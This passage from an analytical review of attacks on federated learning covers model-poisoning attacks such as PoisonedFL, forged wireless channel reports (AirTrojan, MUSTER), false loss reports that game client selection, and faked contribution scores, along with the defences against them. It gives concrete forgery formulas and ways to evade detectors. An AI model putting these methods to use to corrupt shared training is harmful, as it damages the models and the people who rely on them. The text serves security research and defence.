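FLAME groups clients' models by their direction and discards suspicious groups. It resisted PoisonedFL best in another test, on shopping records, where the attack raised its error only from 12% to 28%.

The attack can build up its effect over many rounds, so it doesn't have to defeat a defence in any single one. A trimmed mean keeps the result within the range of the honest values, but the attacker can still push it towards the same end of that range every round. On the shopping records, Multi-Krum discarded about two thirds of the malicious updates, but the rest still raised the error from 11% to 74%. The attack also worked about equally well when Xie and colleagues varied the share of clients drawn per round from 1% to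 100% in tests on pictures of clothes. Even a 1% sample would contain at least one of the 240 fake clients in more than nine rounds out of ten.

A server that can track individual clients could look for this unusual consistency. Xie and colleagues tested a detector that counts how often the signs in each client's updates change between rounds. It identified the fake clients accurately until they began reversing about 8% of their signs, chosen at random, and giving those parameters tiny values. The detector then failed completely, and the attack still reduced the model's accuracy to the level of random guessing.

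### When attackers are almost never chosen

Shejwalkar and colleagues, by contrast, argued in 2021 that federations of phones are highly robust to untargeted attacks in practice, even with simple defences, because the server rarely chooses a malicious client.

They first narrowed down the kinds of attacker. Two kinds of poisoning (data or model), two levels of knowledge (whether the attacker sees the current global model) and two modes of attack (once before training or repeatedly during it) give eight combinations. They judged only two realistic. One attacker tampers with data once, before training starts, and never sees the model. The other breaks into devices, sees the model whenever the server selects one of those devices, and adapts its updates each time. They excluded the rest as contradictory or pointless. For instance, an attacker who has broken into a phone can automatically see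 the model, and would have no reason to change only the data.

Their experiments used federations of 34,000 clients for handwritten characters, 1,000 for CIFAR-10 and 5,000 for shopping records. The server drew 50 clients per round for handwritten characters and 25 for the other two datasets, over 500 to 1,000 rounds. They tested existing attacks and designed stronger ones. Their model poisoning attack trains the model to make more errors, then searches for how much to scale the resulting update to do the most damage despite the server's defence.

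Shejwalkar and colleagues found that, with robust rules, attacks at the shares they considered realistic (0.1% of clients for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning) reduced accuracy by at most one percentage point. Even with 1% malicious clients, the loss stayed below one point in most settings. When they ran the strongest attacks for 5,000 rounds with 0.1% malicious clients, Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean were unaffected, and accuracy under a size limit fell by less than five points. The size limit generally protected the model about as well as the more elaborate rules, while needing roughly as much computation as a plain average. They therefore questioned whether operators need complicated rules.

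They also found that plain averaging did well, although earlier researchers held that a single malicious client could stop it from working. According to the paper's introduction, accuracy fell by two points or less on all three tasks when 0.1% of clients poisoned their data. When 0.01% sent malicious updates (model poisoning), it fell by about four points on CIFAR-10, nine on shopping records and ten on handwritten characters. For handwritten characters, the results section instead gives losses of about five points for data poisoning and two for model poisoning.

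When training on handwritten characters, the server selects 50 clients in each of 500 rounds, making 25,000 selections in total. If 0.01% of clients are malicious, it selects an attacker about 2.5 times on average in the entire run. The average is also 2.5 for CIFAR-10 and about 1.3 for shopping records. However, the CIFAR-10 federation has only 1,000 clients, and 0.01% of that is a tenth of a client, which can't be an actual number of attackers.

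Even so, two or three appearances can destroy a plain average. The attackers scaled their updates by factors as large as 10²⁰, and Shejwalkar and colleagues acknowledge that the model stops learning as soon as the server selects one of these clients. The reported losses in accuracy are small because they compare the highest accuracy the model reached at any point in training. A model that did well for 300 rounds and was then ruined would still get a good score. This measure is fair for an operator who tests the model regularly and keeps the best version, but plain averaging does not protect an operator who releases the final version.

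Larger samples and longer training would also give the attacker many more chances to be chosen. With 1,000 phones per round for 1,000 rounds, both within the typical ranges for such federations, malicious clients making up 0.01% of the population would be chosen about 100 times in total. Shejwalkar and colleagues observed that larger samples made model poisoning more damaging under plain averaging, though not under robust rules. Their work therefore supports a simple limit on update size much more strongly than it supports having no defence.

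Data poisoning is also weak when a malicious client has very little false data, because the client then produces a small update. The strongest attacks on plain averaging used 20,000 to 50,000 false examples per malicious client, while an average honest client had about 20 to 50 examples. Even with 1,000 times as much data as the average honest client, malicious clients did negligible damage when they made up no more than 1% of clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues therefore recommend limiting how much data each client can use for training.

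For federations of organisations, they tested only data poisoning, by malicious users who supply false records to a hospital or bank. It had no noticeable effect in a federation of 50 organisations, even under plain averaging, whether the malicious users were spread out or concentrated in a few organisations. They dismissed model poisoning in this setting as unlikely, because an attacker would have to break into a professionally run institution and stay there, or persuade it to breach its contract. Their experiments therefore don't show what would happen if an institution did turn malicious.

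### Who can register a client?

PoisonedFL appears to contradict these findings, but the two sets of experiments assume very different attackers:

| | Shejwalkar and colleagues | Xie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of malicious clients | genuine devices, taken over | fake devices, simulated in software |
| Malicious share of all clients | 0.01% to 0.1% in the realistic cases | 17% in the main tests |
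| Average number of attackers in a sample | 0.0025 to 0.05 | 24 |
| Rounds | 500 to 1,000 in the main tests | 6,000 to 10,000 |
| Direction of the attack | worked out afresh each time | fixed for all of training |

The most important difference is the number of malicious clients. PoisonedFL defeated most defences on CIFAR-10 even when there were only 5% as many fake clients as genuine ones, although Multi-Krum and FLAME withstood it. That 5% is still 500 times the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues considered realistic for model poisoning.

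PoisonedFL also depends on frequent selection, even though the direction of its updates is random. To choose the size of its next update, the attacker needs the global models from the current and previous rounds. Xie and colleagues assume it always has both because the server sends the model to every client, but in a large federation of phones, only the selected clients receive it. If an attacker controlled 0.01% of clients and the server selected 50 clients per round, the attacker would receive a new model about once in 200 rounds. It could not imitate the latest honest updates, and honest training would undo its pushes before many could add up.

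The disagreement therefore depends on whether an attacker can register fake clients cheaply. Xie and colleagues point out that free software can simulate Android phones on an ordinary computer. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that operators keep such clients out. They cite a news report that Facebook shut down 5.4 billion fake accounts in 2019, and argue that a company with millions of fake accounts should fix its identity checks before it adopts federated learning. This advice is sensible, but it means their conclusion holds only if those checks work, which their experiments did not test.

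The size of the federation also matters. Fake clients equal to 5% of the genuine ones would mean 60 simulated phones in a federation of 1,200 users, but 50 million for an app with a billion users, which the company would have a good chance of noticing. Shejwalkar and colleagues' results are therefore somewhat reassuring for operators of large services with reliable device checks, but a small app that lets anyone join more closely resembles the federation that PoisonedFL defeated.

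Neither set of experiments shows how great the risk from backdoors is, since both measured only general accuracy. Shejwalkar and colleagues note that simple label flipping can plant a backdoor even where it has no effect as an untargeted attack. Bagdasaryan and colleagues' word-prediction backdoor reached an average success rate of 50% under plain averaging when attackers controlled only 0.01% of clients, the same share as Shejwalkar and colleagues' ceiling for model poisoning. Sun and colleagues' backdoor was much less effective with 0.33% of clients, but honest clients in that test could hold data that contradicted it.

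All of this evidence comes from simulations, mostly with small image classifiers. Shejwalkar and colleagues explain that data from real federations is proprietary, so they tried to reproduce production conditions with public datasets. They also reported in 2021 that all the applications they knew of, including those from Google, Apple and WeBank, used plain averaging. Tolpegin and colleagues illustrate the danger of malicious users with a real case, Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which Twitter users quickly taught to produce racist language. But Tay learned from public conversations, so a few persistent users could influence it without waiting for a server to select them.

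## Can an attacker forge the signal by which clients are chosen?

An attacker who can influence client selection doesn't have to rely on being chosen by chance. *Adversarial Attacks on Federated Learning Revisited* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2024) tests an attack called AirTrojan against servers that choose clients by the quality of their wireless connection. Malicious clients send the server false measurements of connection quality. In simulations, the attackers could keep an honest client of their choice out of the sample every time. One kind of backdoor rarely worked without the false measurements, but succeeded on at least 85% of the attacker's inputs with them.

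### Why the server wants to know each client's channel

A base station with several antennas can serve several devices at once on the same frequency. This technique, multi-user MIMO (multiple-input, multiple-output), is part of recent Wi-Fi and 5G standards. AirTrojan assumes that the base station is also the federated learning server, and that the K clients in a sample are the devices it serves at once.

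To keep the signals apart, the station needs each client's channel state information. For each antenna, this records how much the signal weakens and how far its wave shifts on the way to the client. The station uses this information to shape its signals so that the one meant for client A cancels out at client B. If A and B have similar channels, a signal that cancels at B nearly cancels at A too. The best sample therefore has clients with strong but different channels.

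The server in AirTrojan looks for the sample S with the highest total data rate,

$$R(S) = B\sum_{i \in S}\log_2(1+\text{SINR}_i) ,$$

where B is the bandwidth and SINR is the strength of a client's signal divided by interference plus noise. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten clients from 100, so the server uses a greedy algorithm. It tests each remaining client, adds the one that raises the total rate most without causing too much interference, and repeats this until it has K clients. For ten clients, this takes at most 955 tests.

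Suppose a station with two antennas must choose two of the following clients. We simplify each channel to two ordinary numbers, one per antenna.

| Client | Channel | Useful part once A is in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | – |
| B | (1.8, 0.6) | 0.6 |
| C | (0.6, 1) | 1.0 |
| D | (−0.5, 0.9) | 0.9 |

The station first picks A, which has the strongest channel. After that, only the part of another client's channel at right angles to A's is useful, because the rest overlaps with A's. B's channel is nearly as strong as A's but mostly overlaps with it, so the station picks C next.

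### Why clients can lie about their channels

The station broadcasts a known sequence, and each client compares what it receives with what the station sent, then reports the result. *Vulnerability and Protection of Channel State Information in Multiuser MIMO Networks* (Tung, Han and colleagues, 2014) explains that these reports must be fast, because a delay of more than 200 milliseconds can halve the network's capacity. Clients therefore send them unencrypted. Anyone in range can overhear the reports and learn the honest clients' channels, and the station normally accepts whatever a client reports.

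Both of AirTrojan's attacks come from earlier work on Wi-Fi by Hou, Bi and colleagues (2022), in *MUSTER*. In the first, the attacker takes the place of a client that the station would have chosen. It could simply report an amplified copy of the victim's channel, but this would also amplify the overlap with other clients. The copy would also be easy to detect, because two devices' channels never match exactly. The attacker instead splits the victim's channel into the useful part, $h_\perp$, and the part that overlaps with other chosen clients, $h_\parallel$, and reports

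$$\tilde h = \alpha\,h_\perp + \beta\,h_\parallel , \qquad \alpha > 1,\; \beta < 1 .$$

If the victim is C, the two parts are (0, 1) and (0.6, 0). With Lyu and colleagues' values of α = 1.2 and β = 0.5, the attacker reports (0.3, 1.2). The useful part of this report has length 1.2, compared with 1 for C, so the station selects the attacker over C. Even with a free place, the station would have no reason to add C, because C's useful part points in the same direction as the attacker's.

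Lyu and colleagues print a slightly different formula, which adds β times the useful part to α times the victim's whole channel. Taken literally, their formula would increase the overlap instead of reducing it. The attacker would still beat C, with a useful part of 1.7.

In the second attack, the attacker's false report helps a partner that reports its own channel honestly. Suppose the partner is D, which narrowly loses to C. The attacker reports (2.16, 1.2), which is stronger than A's channel, overlaps heavily with C's and is at right angles to D's. The station chooses the attacker first. The useful parts of the other channels are then 1.03 for D, 0.97 for A, 0.58 for C and 0.35 for B, so the station chooses D second.

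The partner could forge its own report instead, but Hou and colleagues point out that the station would then shape its signals for a channel that doesn't exist, and the partner could hardly decode them. The first attack has the same problem, because the attacker must receive the global model to train a convincing update. AirTrojan's simulations assume that a client chosen on a false report can take part normally. That may be realistic if the server broadcasts the same model to everyone without separating the signals.

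Attackers also need to know how the station chooses clients, but manufacturers usually keep this secret. Hou and colleagues trained a neural network on 10,000 overheard sets of reports and the resulting choices, and it predicted the chosen group correctly about 98.6% of the time.

### How well the attacks changed the sample

Lyu and colleagues simulated 100 clients, of which the server chose 10, 15 or 20. They ran the selection 10,000 times for each setting, with one attacker and, in the second attack, one partner. The rank in the table is where the attacker (when displacing a victim) or the partner (when being lifted) stood among all 100 clients before the attack.

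| Attack | K | Rank 20 | Rank 40 | Rank 60 | Rank 80 | Rank 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displacing a victim | 10, 15 or 20 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Lifting a partner | 10 | 100% | 79.7% | 63.7% | 11.0% | 0.7% |
| Lifting a partner | 15 | 100% | 79.8% | 65.6% | 11.9% | 0.8% |
| Lifting a partner | 20 | 100% | 81.0% | 68.7% | 13.8% | 1.2% |

The attacker's true rank doesn't affect displacement, because the false report replaces its real channel. A partner still depends on its own real channel, since the attacker can only weaken the partner's competitors. One entry is also less impressive than it looks, because when the server chooses 20 clients, the client in 20th place should be selected without any help.

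Hou and colleagues obtained similar results with real radios. Their base station had four antennas and served four of 18 devices at a time. They tested four selection algorithms that rely on channel reports, with 1,000 runs each. The station normally chose the victim about 200 to 240 times per algorithm, but under attack it did so only five to eight times, a reduction of 96 to 97%. Attempts to get a partner chosen succeeded in 91 to 95% of the runs in which the station would otherwise have passed over the partner.

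Both attacks worked less well when the station also applied a fairness rule that gave lower priority to users it had recently served. Displacement then succeeded 41 to 65% of the time and lifting a partner 14 to 49%, and the rates were lower when the rule was stricter. The rule reduces the network's total data rate, and Hou and colleagues add that a partner could get around it by changing its network identity after each turn.

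### What forged selection did for poisoning

Lyu and colleagues then tested whether these attacks help malicious clients poison a model. They trained small image classifiers on MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, dividing the images evenly among the clients. The server combined updates by plain averaging or one of six robust rules.

They compared five ways for attackers to enter the sample. In the first two, one or two attackers were guaranteed a place in every round, as many poisoning studies assume. In the third, two of the 100 clients were attackers who reported their channels honestly, so they had no help in getting selected. In the last two, the attackers either took victims' places or helped two partners get selected.

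The clearest results came from a semantic backdoor, whose trigger is a feature that occurs naturally in the images. The table gives the range of attack success rates across the seven aggregation rules.

| Selection | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attacker guaranteed | 91.6–99.3% | 90.6–93.2% | 85.1–86.1% |
| Two attackers guaranteed | 91.4–99.2% | 91.0–93.2% | 85.3–86.1% |
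| Two attackers, no forgery | 2.3–15.6% | 3.6–11.4% | 6.1–10.1% |
| Displacing victims | 92.8–99.2% | 90.3–93.1% | 85.2–85.9% |
| Lifting partners | 92.9–99.5% | 91.7–93.2% | 85.3–86.1% |

Forging channel reports therefore helped the attacker as much as guaranteed selection did. The same was true of a second, stealthier backdoor, whose success rate stayed below 10% without forgery but rose with forgery to about its level under guaranteed selection.

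None of the robust rules stopped the semantic backdoor once attackers were selected. The median's failure is surprising because it keeps a single malicious value within the range of the honest ones, yet with one attacker guaranteed selection, the backdoor still succeeded on 98% of inputs on MNIST. This may be because honest clients' data hardly contradicted the backdoor, so even small changes toward it added up over many rounds.

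The rules did much better against untargeted attacks. Lyu and colleagues used two, one designed to defeat Krum and one to defeat the trimmed mean. The global model's accuracy on MNIST was as follows:

| Attack | Rule | One guaranteed | Two guaranteed | No forgery | Displacing victims | Lifting partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On Krum | Plain average | 10% | 10% | 92% | 15% | 15% |
| On Krum | Krum | 13% | 13% | 96% | 13% | 13% |
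| On Krum | Multi-Krum | 83% | 78% | 96% | 86% | 69% |
| On Krum | Trimmed mean | 96% | 83% | 97% | 96% | 80% |
| On Krum | FLTrust | 96% | 96% | 97% | 96% | 84% |
| On trimmed mean | Plain average | 17% | 10% | 94% | 23% | 10% |
| On trimmed mean | Trimmed mean | 44% | 11% | 97% | 53% | 10% |
| On trimmed mean | Multi-Krum | 92% | 91% | 96% | 92% | 91% |
| Either | Median, Bulyan | 96% | 96% | 96% | 96% | 96–97% |

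The median and Bulyan stayed accurate in nearly every setting, even when attackers had guaranteed places. Across all three datasets, their accuracy was never more than four percentage points below the result without forgery. The median lost at most about 2.5 points, on CIFAR-10. Bulyan's worst result was 73.5% on Fashion-MNIST, compared with 77.4% without forgery. FLTrust was equally reliable apart from the one drop to 84%. An operator worried only about overall accuracy could have made the forgery almost harmless by choosing one of these rules.

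When two attackers forged reports to displace victims, the results were usually close to those with one guaranteed attacker. For example, the trimmed mean's accuracy under the attack designed for it was 53% with displacement, 44% with one guaranteed attacker and 11% with two. Perhaps both attackers often imitated the same victim, which would make their reports so similar that the server could take only one of them. Lifting partners was often at least as damaging as having two guaranteed attackers, possibly because both the attackers and their partners could enter the sample.

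### Would a random draw have kept the attackers out?

Lyu and colleagues conclude that AirTrojan is necessary for advanced poisoning attacks to succeed. Their comparison doesn't support such a general claim, because the server without forgery ranked clients by channel quality and did not draw them at random. A uniform draw of ten clients from 100 would include at least one of the two attackers with probability

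$$1 - \frac{90 \times 89}{100 \times 99} = 19\% .$$

The probability that a sample includes an attacker is 28% for samples of 15 clients and 36% for samples of 20. Even with samples of ten, an attacker would take part in nine or ten of every 50 rounds without forging anything.

That would have been more than enough for Bagdasaryan and colleagues' backdoor, which needed an attacker to be selected only once under plain averaging. Lyu and colleagues' semantic backdoor succeeded at most 16% of the time under plain averaging, which therefore suggests that their attackers were rarely selected when they didn't forge the signal, although differences between the attacks could also have contributed.

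How often attackers would be selected depends on how the channels change. If each client's channel stays the same throughout training, a ranking picks the same clients every round, and an attacker with a weak connection is never selected. If the channels change randomly from round to round and all clients have equally good connections on average, every client has the same chance, much as in a uniform draw. The low success rates fit the case of unchanging channels better.

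The experiments therefore mainly compare attackers who are nearly always selected with attackers who are almost never selected. They show that forgery can defeat a selection rule based on channel reports, but not how much worse off the server would be than with random selection. Compared with random selection, forgery could at most raise an attacker's chance of being selected in each round from 10% to 100% with K = 10, or from 20% to 100% with K = 20. That could matter a great deal for attacks whose effect fades between the rounds in which the attacker is selected, but many backdoors would succeed without forgery.

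### How realistic are the channels and the data?

Lyu and colleagues drew the channels from Rayleigh fading, a standard statistical model in which radio waves arrive by many indirect paths, and assumed that each client's channel was independent of the others. Real devices close to each other may have correlated channels. Hou and colleagues' results with real radios make it more plausible that the attacks would work outside a simulation, but their experiments involved only 18 devices and no model training.

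Timing is a bigger obstacle to using channel reports for selection. A wireless channel typically stays stable for between one hundred and several hundred milliseconds, according to *SecCSI* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026). *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* gives typical figures for training on phones that imply rounds of between nine seconds and half an hour. If a server chose a client for its excellent channel, the channel report would therefore be out of date by the time the client finished training. An average over a longer period would make more sense. Clients might be able to falsify that too, but AirTrojan's results don't show how easily.

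Many existing systems don't meet the assumption that the server is also the base station. A company that trains a keyboard model over the internet doesn't control the phone masts or Wi-Fi routers its users connect to, and normally doesn't see their channel reports. Serving 10 to 20 clients at once also requires at least as many antennas as clients, but a Wi-Fi 6 transmitter has at most eight, according to Hou and colleagues. AirTrojan is more relevant to a 5G operator or a factory that trains models over its own network.

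Many real devices also report less than the attack assumes. Sur, Pefkianakis and colleagues (2016), in *Practical MU-MIMO User Selection on 802.11ac Commodity Networks*, note that ordinary 802.11ac Wi-Fi devices don't send full channel state information. Meneghello, Restuccia and Rossi (2024), in *WHACK*, object that earlier work on false reports assumed uncompressed data, whereas current Wi-Fi and 5G standards compress it. Their own attack works through compressed reports, so compression doesn't rule out forgery. But an attacker would know the other clients' channels less precisely, which could make it harder to displace one particular victim.

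Dividing the data evenly makes robust rules look better, because they work best when honest updates are alike. The near-perfect record of the median and Bulyan might not carry over to uneven data. The even division also hides the harm that displacement can do on its own. Lyu and colleagues found that changing the sample without sending harmful updates did not reduce the model's accuracy. When all clients have the same kind of data, any of them can replace another. But if the victim were the only hospital with scans of a rare disease, shutting it out would remove those scans from training, even if every update the server received were honest.

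### Was AirTrojan the first attack on client selection?

Lyu and colleagues describe their work as the first to investigate how to attack client selection in federated learning. That claim is defensible only if it is limited to clients that manipulate selection from outside the server. Other researchers had already studied dishonest servers that bias the sample, and Németh and colleagues had warned of dishonest clients in 2022.

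The wireless part of the attack is older. Tung and colleagues showed in 2014 that false channel reports could let a device eavesdrop on others or gain a larger share of the station's power. *Impact of Channel State Misreporting on Multi-user Massive MIMO Scheduling Performance* (2018) analysed how false reports affect a station that serves users in groups.

*On User Selective Eavesdropping Attacks in MU-MIMO* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) used false reports to influence which users the station selected. The attacker could eavesdrop on a victim only while the station served both of them together, so it reported a channel nearly at right angles to the victim's to make them look like a good match. This attack was published three years before MUSTER, which Lyu and colleagues credit as the first attack on user selection in such networks. AirTrojan was new in combining forged selection with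 model poisoning and measuring the result.

No independent replication appears to have been published. Lyu and colleagues released their code, so other researchers could repeat the experiments with uneven data and uniform random client selection as the baseline.

### Detecting false channel reports

Lyu and colleagues name several possible defences but test none. Encrypting the reports would make it harder to imitate a particular victim, because attackers could no longer read the victim's channel report. Encryption would not stop a client from lying about its own channel, and it would add delay.

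Hou and colleagues' defence, reciprocal consistency checking, uses the fact that radio waves travel the same way in both directions. When a client sends its report, the station can measure the channel from that transmission. The two measurements won't be identical, because each device's electronics distort them, but the distortion should be the same for every antenna. The station therefore divides the reported value $h_n$ for each antenna by its own measurement $m_n$ and calculates how much the ratios vary:

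$$\delta = \frac{1}{A}\sum_{n=1}^{A}\left|\frac{h_n}{m_n} - \bar r\right|^2 ,$$

where A is the number of antennas and $\bar r$ is the average ratio. If an honest client's four ratios are all 1.1, δ is zero. An attacker that imitates someone else's channel will usually produce four different ratios. It could transmit more strongly to mislead the station, but with a single antenna this would change all the station's measurements by the same factor and leave the mismatch in place.

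With a limit of δ = 0.06, the check detected 99.32% of false reports and wrongly flagged 0.05% of honest ones. If 100 honest clients reported in each of 500 rounds, it would raise about 25 false alarms, so a server should probably ignore a suspicious report for one round before banning the client. Hou and colleagues tested the check on 1,000 pairs of measurements from their own small network. The check requires the two directions to use the same frequency, which not all mobile networks do.

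Wang, Chen and colleagues apply the same principle to angles. Their method, AngleSec, compares the directions implied by a client's report with the directions from which its transmission arrives. In tests with real radios, it detected more than 99% of false reports.

Other defences prevent clients from learning their true channels. In CSIsec, by Tung and colleagues, the station secretly changes the supposedly known sequence, so only the station can work out the real channels from the reports. Liu and colleagues note that several attackers working together later found a way around it.

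SecCSI detects forged reports using a panel that reflects radio waves and that the station can adjust electronically. The station measures every channel four times in quick succession, using different panel settings that the clients don't know. It can predict how honest reports should change between settings, so it can identify a forgery when the reports don't change that way.

In simulations with four antennas, SecCSI detected more than 95% of false reports when the alarm threshold was at most 1.3, even with poor channel measurements. With similarly poor measurements, false alarms fell below 25% only when the threshold was above 1.4, so the two figures come from different settings. Flagging up to a quarter of honest cases would be a serious problem for a federation that needs their data. More accurate measurements reduced the false alarms. Liu and colleagues tested SecCSI against three known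 attacks and random forgeries, but not against MUSTER, so its performance against the reports that AirTrojan uses is still unknown.

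## Can attackers win places by false reports, fake clients or blocking others?

AirTrojan's forged channel reports work only if the server selects clients based on their wireless channels. A server that selects by reported loss is easier to deceive. The loss is the global model's error on a client's own data. The server doesn't have access to that data, so it can't check the reported loss. Attackers can also change the group the server selects from, by registering fake clients or blocking honest clients' traffic.

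### Reporting a high loss

Servers have a good reason to ask for the loss. If the model does badly on a client's data, that client probably has more to teach it than one whose data the model already handles well. Cho, Wang and Joshi (2020), in *Client Selection in Federated Learning*, turned this into a rule called Power-of-Choice. The server first draws d candidates at random, where d lies between K and N, and clients with more data have a higher chance. It sends them the current model, and each candidate reports its average loss,

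$$F_i(w_t) = \frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{\xi} f(w_t, \xi) ,$$

where f is the error on one example ξ and the sum covers all $n_i$ of the client's examples. The server then keeps the K candidates with the highest losses. Cho and colleagues report that training converged up to three times as fast as with random selection and reached 10% higher test accuracy. With only a third as many clients per round, it was still twice as fast.

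Suppose the server has two places and five candidates, whose true losses are 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3. It should choose the first two. If the fifth candidate is malicious, it can report a loss of 1.0 without using any extra resources, and the server will then choose it and the first candidate, leaving out the second.

The random draw of candidates limits the advantage of lying, because only candidates can report. If all clients hold equal amounts of data, a single liar gets a place with probability d/N, compared with K/N under a uniform draw. In the next table, ten of the 100 clients are malicious, the sample size is ten, and every attacker reports a higher loss than any honest client.

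| Candidates d | Attackers' average places out of ten | Rounds in which they hold at least five |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (same as a uniform draw) | 1 | 0.07% |
| 20 | 2 | 2.5% |
| 50 | 5 | 63% |
| 100 | 10 | 100% |

A larger d lets the server find more clients with high losses, but it also lets more malicious clients win places by reporting false losses. With 50 candidates, a coordinate-wise median would lose its guarantee in most rounds, even though only a tenth of the clients are malicious.

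Attackers may also be able to manipulate the draw of candidates, since it depends on how much data each client has. If the server trusts clients to report this accurately, an attacker who claims as much data as all other clients combined will almost certainly be a candidate in every round.

False reports of high loss would slow training even if the liars then sent honest updates. Cho and colleagues attribute the faster convergence from selecting high-loss clients to the selection skew, which is the average excess loss of the selected clients divided by the average excess loss of all clients. A client's excess loss is its loss minus the lowest loss it could reach on its own data. Random selection has a skew of 1, and a higher skew means faster convergence. If the selection rule normally achieves a skew of 2 and liars with average excess loss take half the places, the skew falls to 1.5.

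Even without liars, this speed has a price. Under Cho and colleagues' assumptions, which include a simple bowl-shaped error function, the guarantee allows for a permanent error of up to

$$\frac{8L\Gamma}{3\mu}\left(\frac{\tilde\rho}{\bar\rho}-1\right) .$$

Γ grows as the data become more uneven, and L and μ limit the curvature of the error function. $\bar\rho$ is the lowest skew the rule can produce, and $\tilde\rho$ is the highest, measured at the best possible model. Both are 1 for random selection, so the error vanishes. Cho and colleagues found the error negligible in their experiments.

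Németh and colleagues describe how FedCS asks clients to estimate their own training time and admits those whose estimates are below a limit. An attacker that doesn't train at all could give a short estimate and meet it.

### Oort's safeguards

Lai, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Oort*, combined loss with speed. Their rule gives each client a utility,

$$U_i = n_i\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{j=1}^{n_i} \ell_j^2}\;\times\;\min\left(1,\left(\frac{\tau}{\tau_i}\right)^{\alpha}\right) .$$

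The first factor combines the amount of data with the losses $\ell_j$ on the individual examples. The second lowers the utility of clients whose training time $\tau_i$ exceeds the preferred time τ, but gives no bonus to clients that finish sooner. With α = 2, as in the experiments, a client with 100 examples and a loss of 1 on each has a utility of 100 if it finishes on time, but only 25 if it takes twice as long.

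In simulations with up to 1.66 million clients, Oort reached a target accuracy 1.2 to 14.1 times as fast as random selection. The largest speedups were on 1.6 million photographs divided among 14,477 clients. On speech recordings from 2,618 clients, Oort was only 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast.

The server can measure the training time itself, but each client computes the combined loss and reports it. Lai, Zhu and colleagues recognised that a client might deliberately report an arbitrarily high loss, and they built in three safeguards:

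- The server caps each utility, for example at the value that 95% of clients stay below.
- It stops favouring a client that it has selected more than ten times.
- It chooses at random within the top group, with higher chances for higher utilities. The group includes every client with at least 95% of the utility needed for a place.

The server also reserves 90% of places at first, and later about 20%, for clients it hasn't tried, and it prefers fast devices for them. An attacker must win one of these places before it can report a loss.

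The safeguards' effect depends on the size of the federation. Suppose the server has tried 10,000 clients and selects 100 per round, 80 of them by utility. The cap makes the top 500 clients equal, so a liar among them has at most a 16% chance of being one of the 80, which is 16 times its chance in a uniform draw. The liar would use up its permitted selections in about 70 rounds, compared with about 1,100 under uniform selection. The limit on selections therefore restrains an attack that needs constant participation, but it does not stop a backdoor that needs only one round.

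In a federation of 30 clients, the top 5% is one or two clients, so a client whose false report is reduced to the cap still ranks at or near the top. The limit of ten selections is also impractical. If the server chooses ten of the 30 clients in each round, it selects the average client about 33 times in 100 rounds, so every client would soon reach the limit and the server would have none left to favour. Even in a large federation, an attacker could get around the limit by registering again under a new identity.

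Lai, Zhu and colleagues tested Oort with flipped labels, which raise a client's loss, and with random noise added to the clients' utility scores. Oort still trained faster than random selection in both cases. But the clients with flipped labels trained normally on bad data, and no client reported a false loss to get selected and send a harmful update.

### Six noisy clients

In *Noise-aware Client Selection for carbon-efficient Federated Learning via Gradient Norm Thresholding*, Wilhelm, Yilmaz and Kao (2026) found that Oort can favour clients with bad data in a small federation. They divided CIFAR-10 among 30 clients and added heavy random noise to the images of six. The server chose ten clients per round. A uniform draw would have given the noisy clients two places on average, but Oort consistently favoured them, which reduced the model's accuracy. The researchers used only the part of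 Oort's utility that depends on loss and data. They note that Oort can optionally exclude clients after a certain number of rounds, but keeps favouring the noisy ones until then.

These clients honestly reported their losses and trained as instructed. Their losses were high only because noisy images are hard to classify. An attacker would not need noisy data, or any data. It could report whatever loss would get it selected and send an update designed to do damage. The experiment makes such an attack plausible because it confirms that clients reporting high losses get selected, but it doesn't measure how well lying works or how much harm would follow.

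Wilhelm and colleagues' remedy is to test every client once at the start. Each client computes a utility from the lengths of its gradients instead of its losses, and the server keeps client i only if

$$U_i^{\text{grad}} \;\ge\; c\,\max_j U_j^{\text{grad}} .$$

With c = 0.5, this filtered out the noisy clients, and training became faster, more stable and more accurate.

An attacker could use this filter to exclude honest clients, because the threshold depends on the highest report. If honest values range from 40 to 80, the threshold is 40 and everyone stays. An attacker who reports 120 raises it to 60, which excludes every honest client below 60 from the rest of training. A report of 200 would exclude them all. The method deals with accidental noise, and Wilhelm and colleagues did not test it against false reports.

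### Faking a contribution

Some servers estimate how much each client contributed to the model, usually to decide how to share rewards. *ACE* (Xu, Jia and colleagues, 2024) attacked five such methods. Two compare a client's update with the combined update, and one measures the accuracy of the client's model on the server's own test data. The other two estimate how much worse the global model would be without the client, and one of these averages that difference over different groups of clients (the Shapley value).

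The attack relies on the fact that all five tend to reward updates that resemble the combined one. A malicious client therefore doesn't train on its poor data but predicts the combined update. Writing $\Delta_{t-1} = w_t - w_{t-1}$ for the global model's last change, the prediction is

$$\hat\Delta_t = \Delta_{t-1} - H_t\,\Delta_{t-1} ,$$

where the matrix $H_t$ describes how the combined update changes as the model moves. The attacker estimates its effect from the last few global models. If a parameter last changed by 0.10 and H is 0.2 for that parameter, the attacker sends 0.08. When the correction is larger than the last change itself, the prediction is probably unreliable, and the attacker repeats the last change with a little noise. Making a prediction took 0.004 seconds in one test, compared with 1.1 seconds for real training.

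Xu and colleagues mostly used ten clients and made the one with the lowest score malicious. In a test with 200 kinds of images, the attack raised that client from last place to second. In other tests with 10, 20 and 50 clients, the malicious client reached first place in 14 of 18 settings. The global model's accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of the best result. Multi-Krum, the trimmed mean and three other defences identified the attacker less reliably than random guessing, because its updates were neither unusually different from the others nor unusually similar to them.

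The attacker in these experiments wanted a larger reward, but the same trick should also win places in the sample if the server favors clients with high scores, as reputation-based selection does. The updates that earn the score do no harm, so the attacker would have to build up a good record and then switch to poisoning. The more slowly its score then fell, the longer it could keep its places.

A score based on similarity to the combined update might not fall at all. Xu and colleagues prove that, when the server combines updates by a weighted average, an attacker can outscore any other client by sending a large enough update, because a large update pulls the average towards itself. This can reward poisoning. In the earlier example of nine honest updates of +0.1 and a malicious one of −1.9, the average is −0.1. The attacker's update points in the same direction as the average and the honest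 updates point the opposite way, so the attacker would get the highest score.

### Adding fake clients

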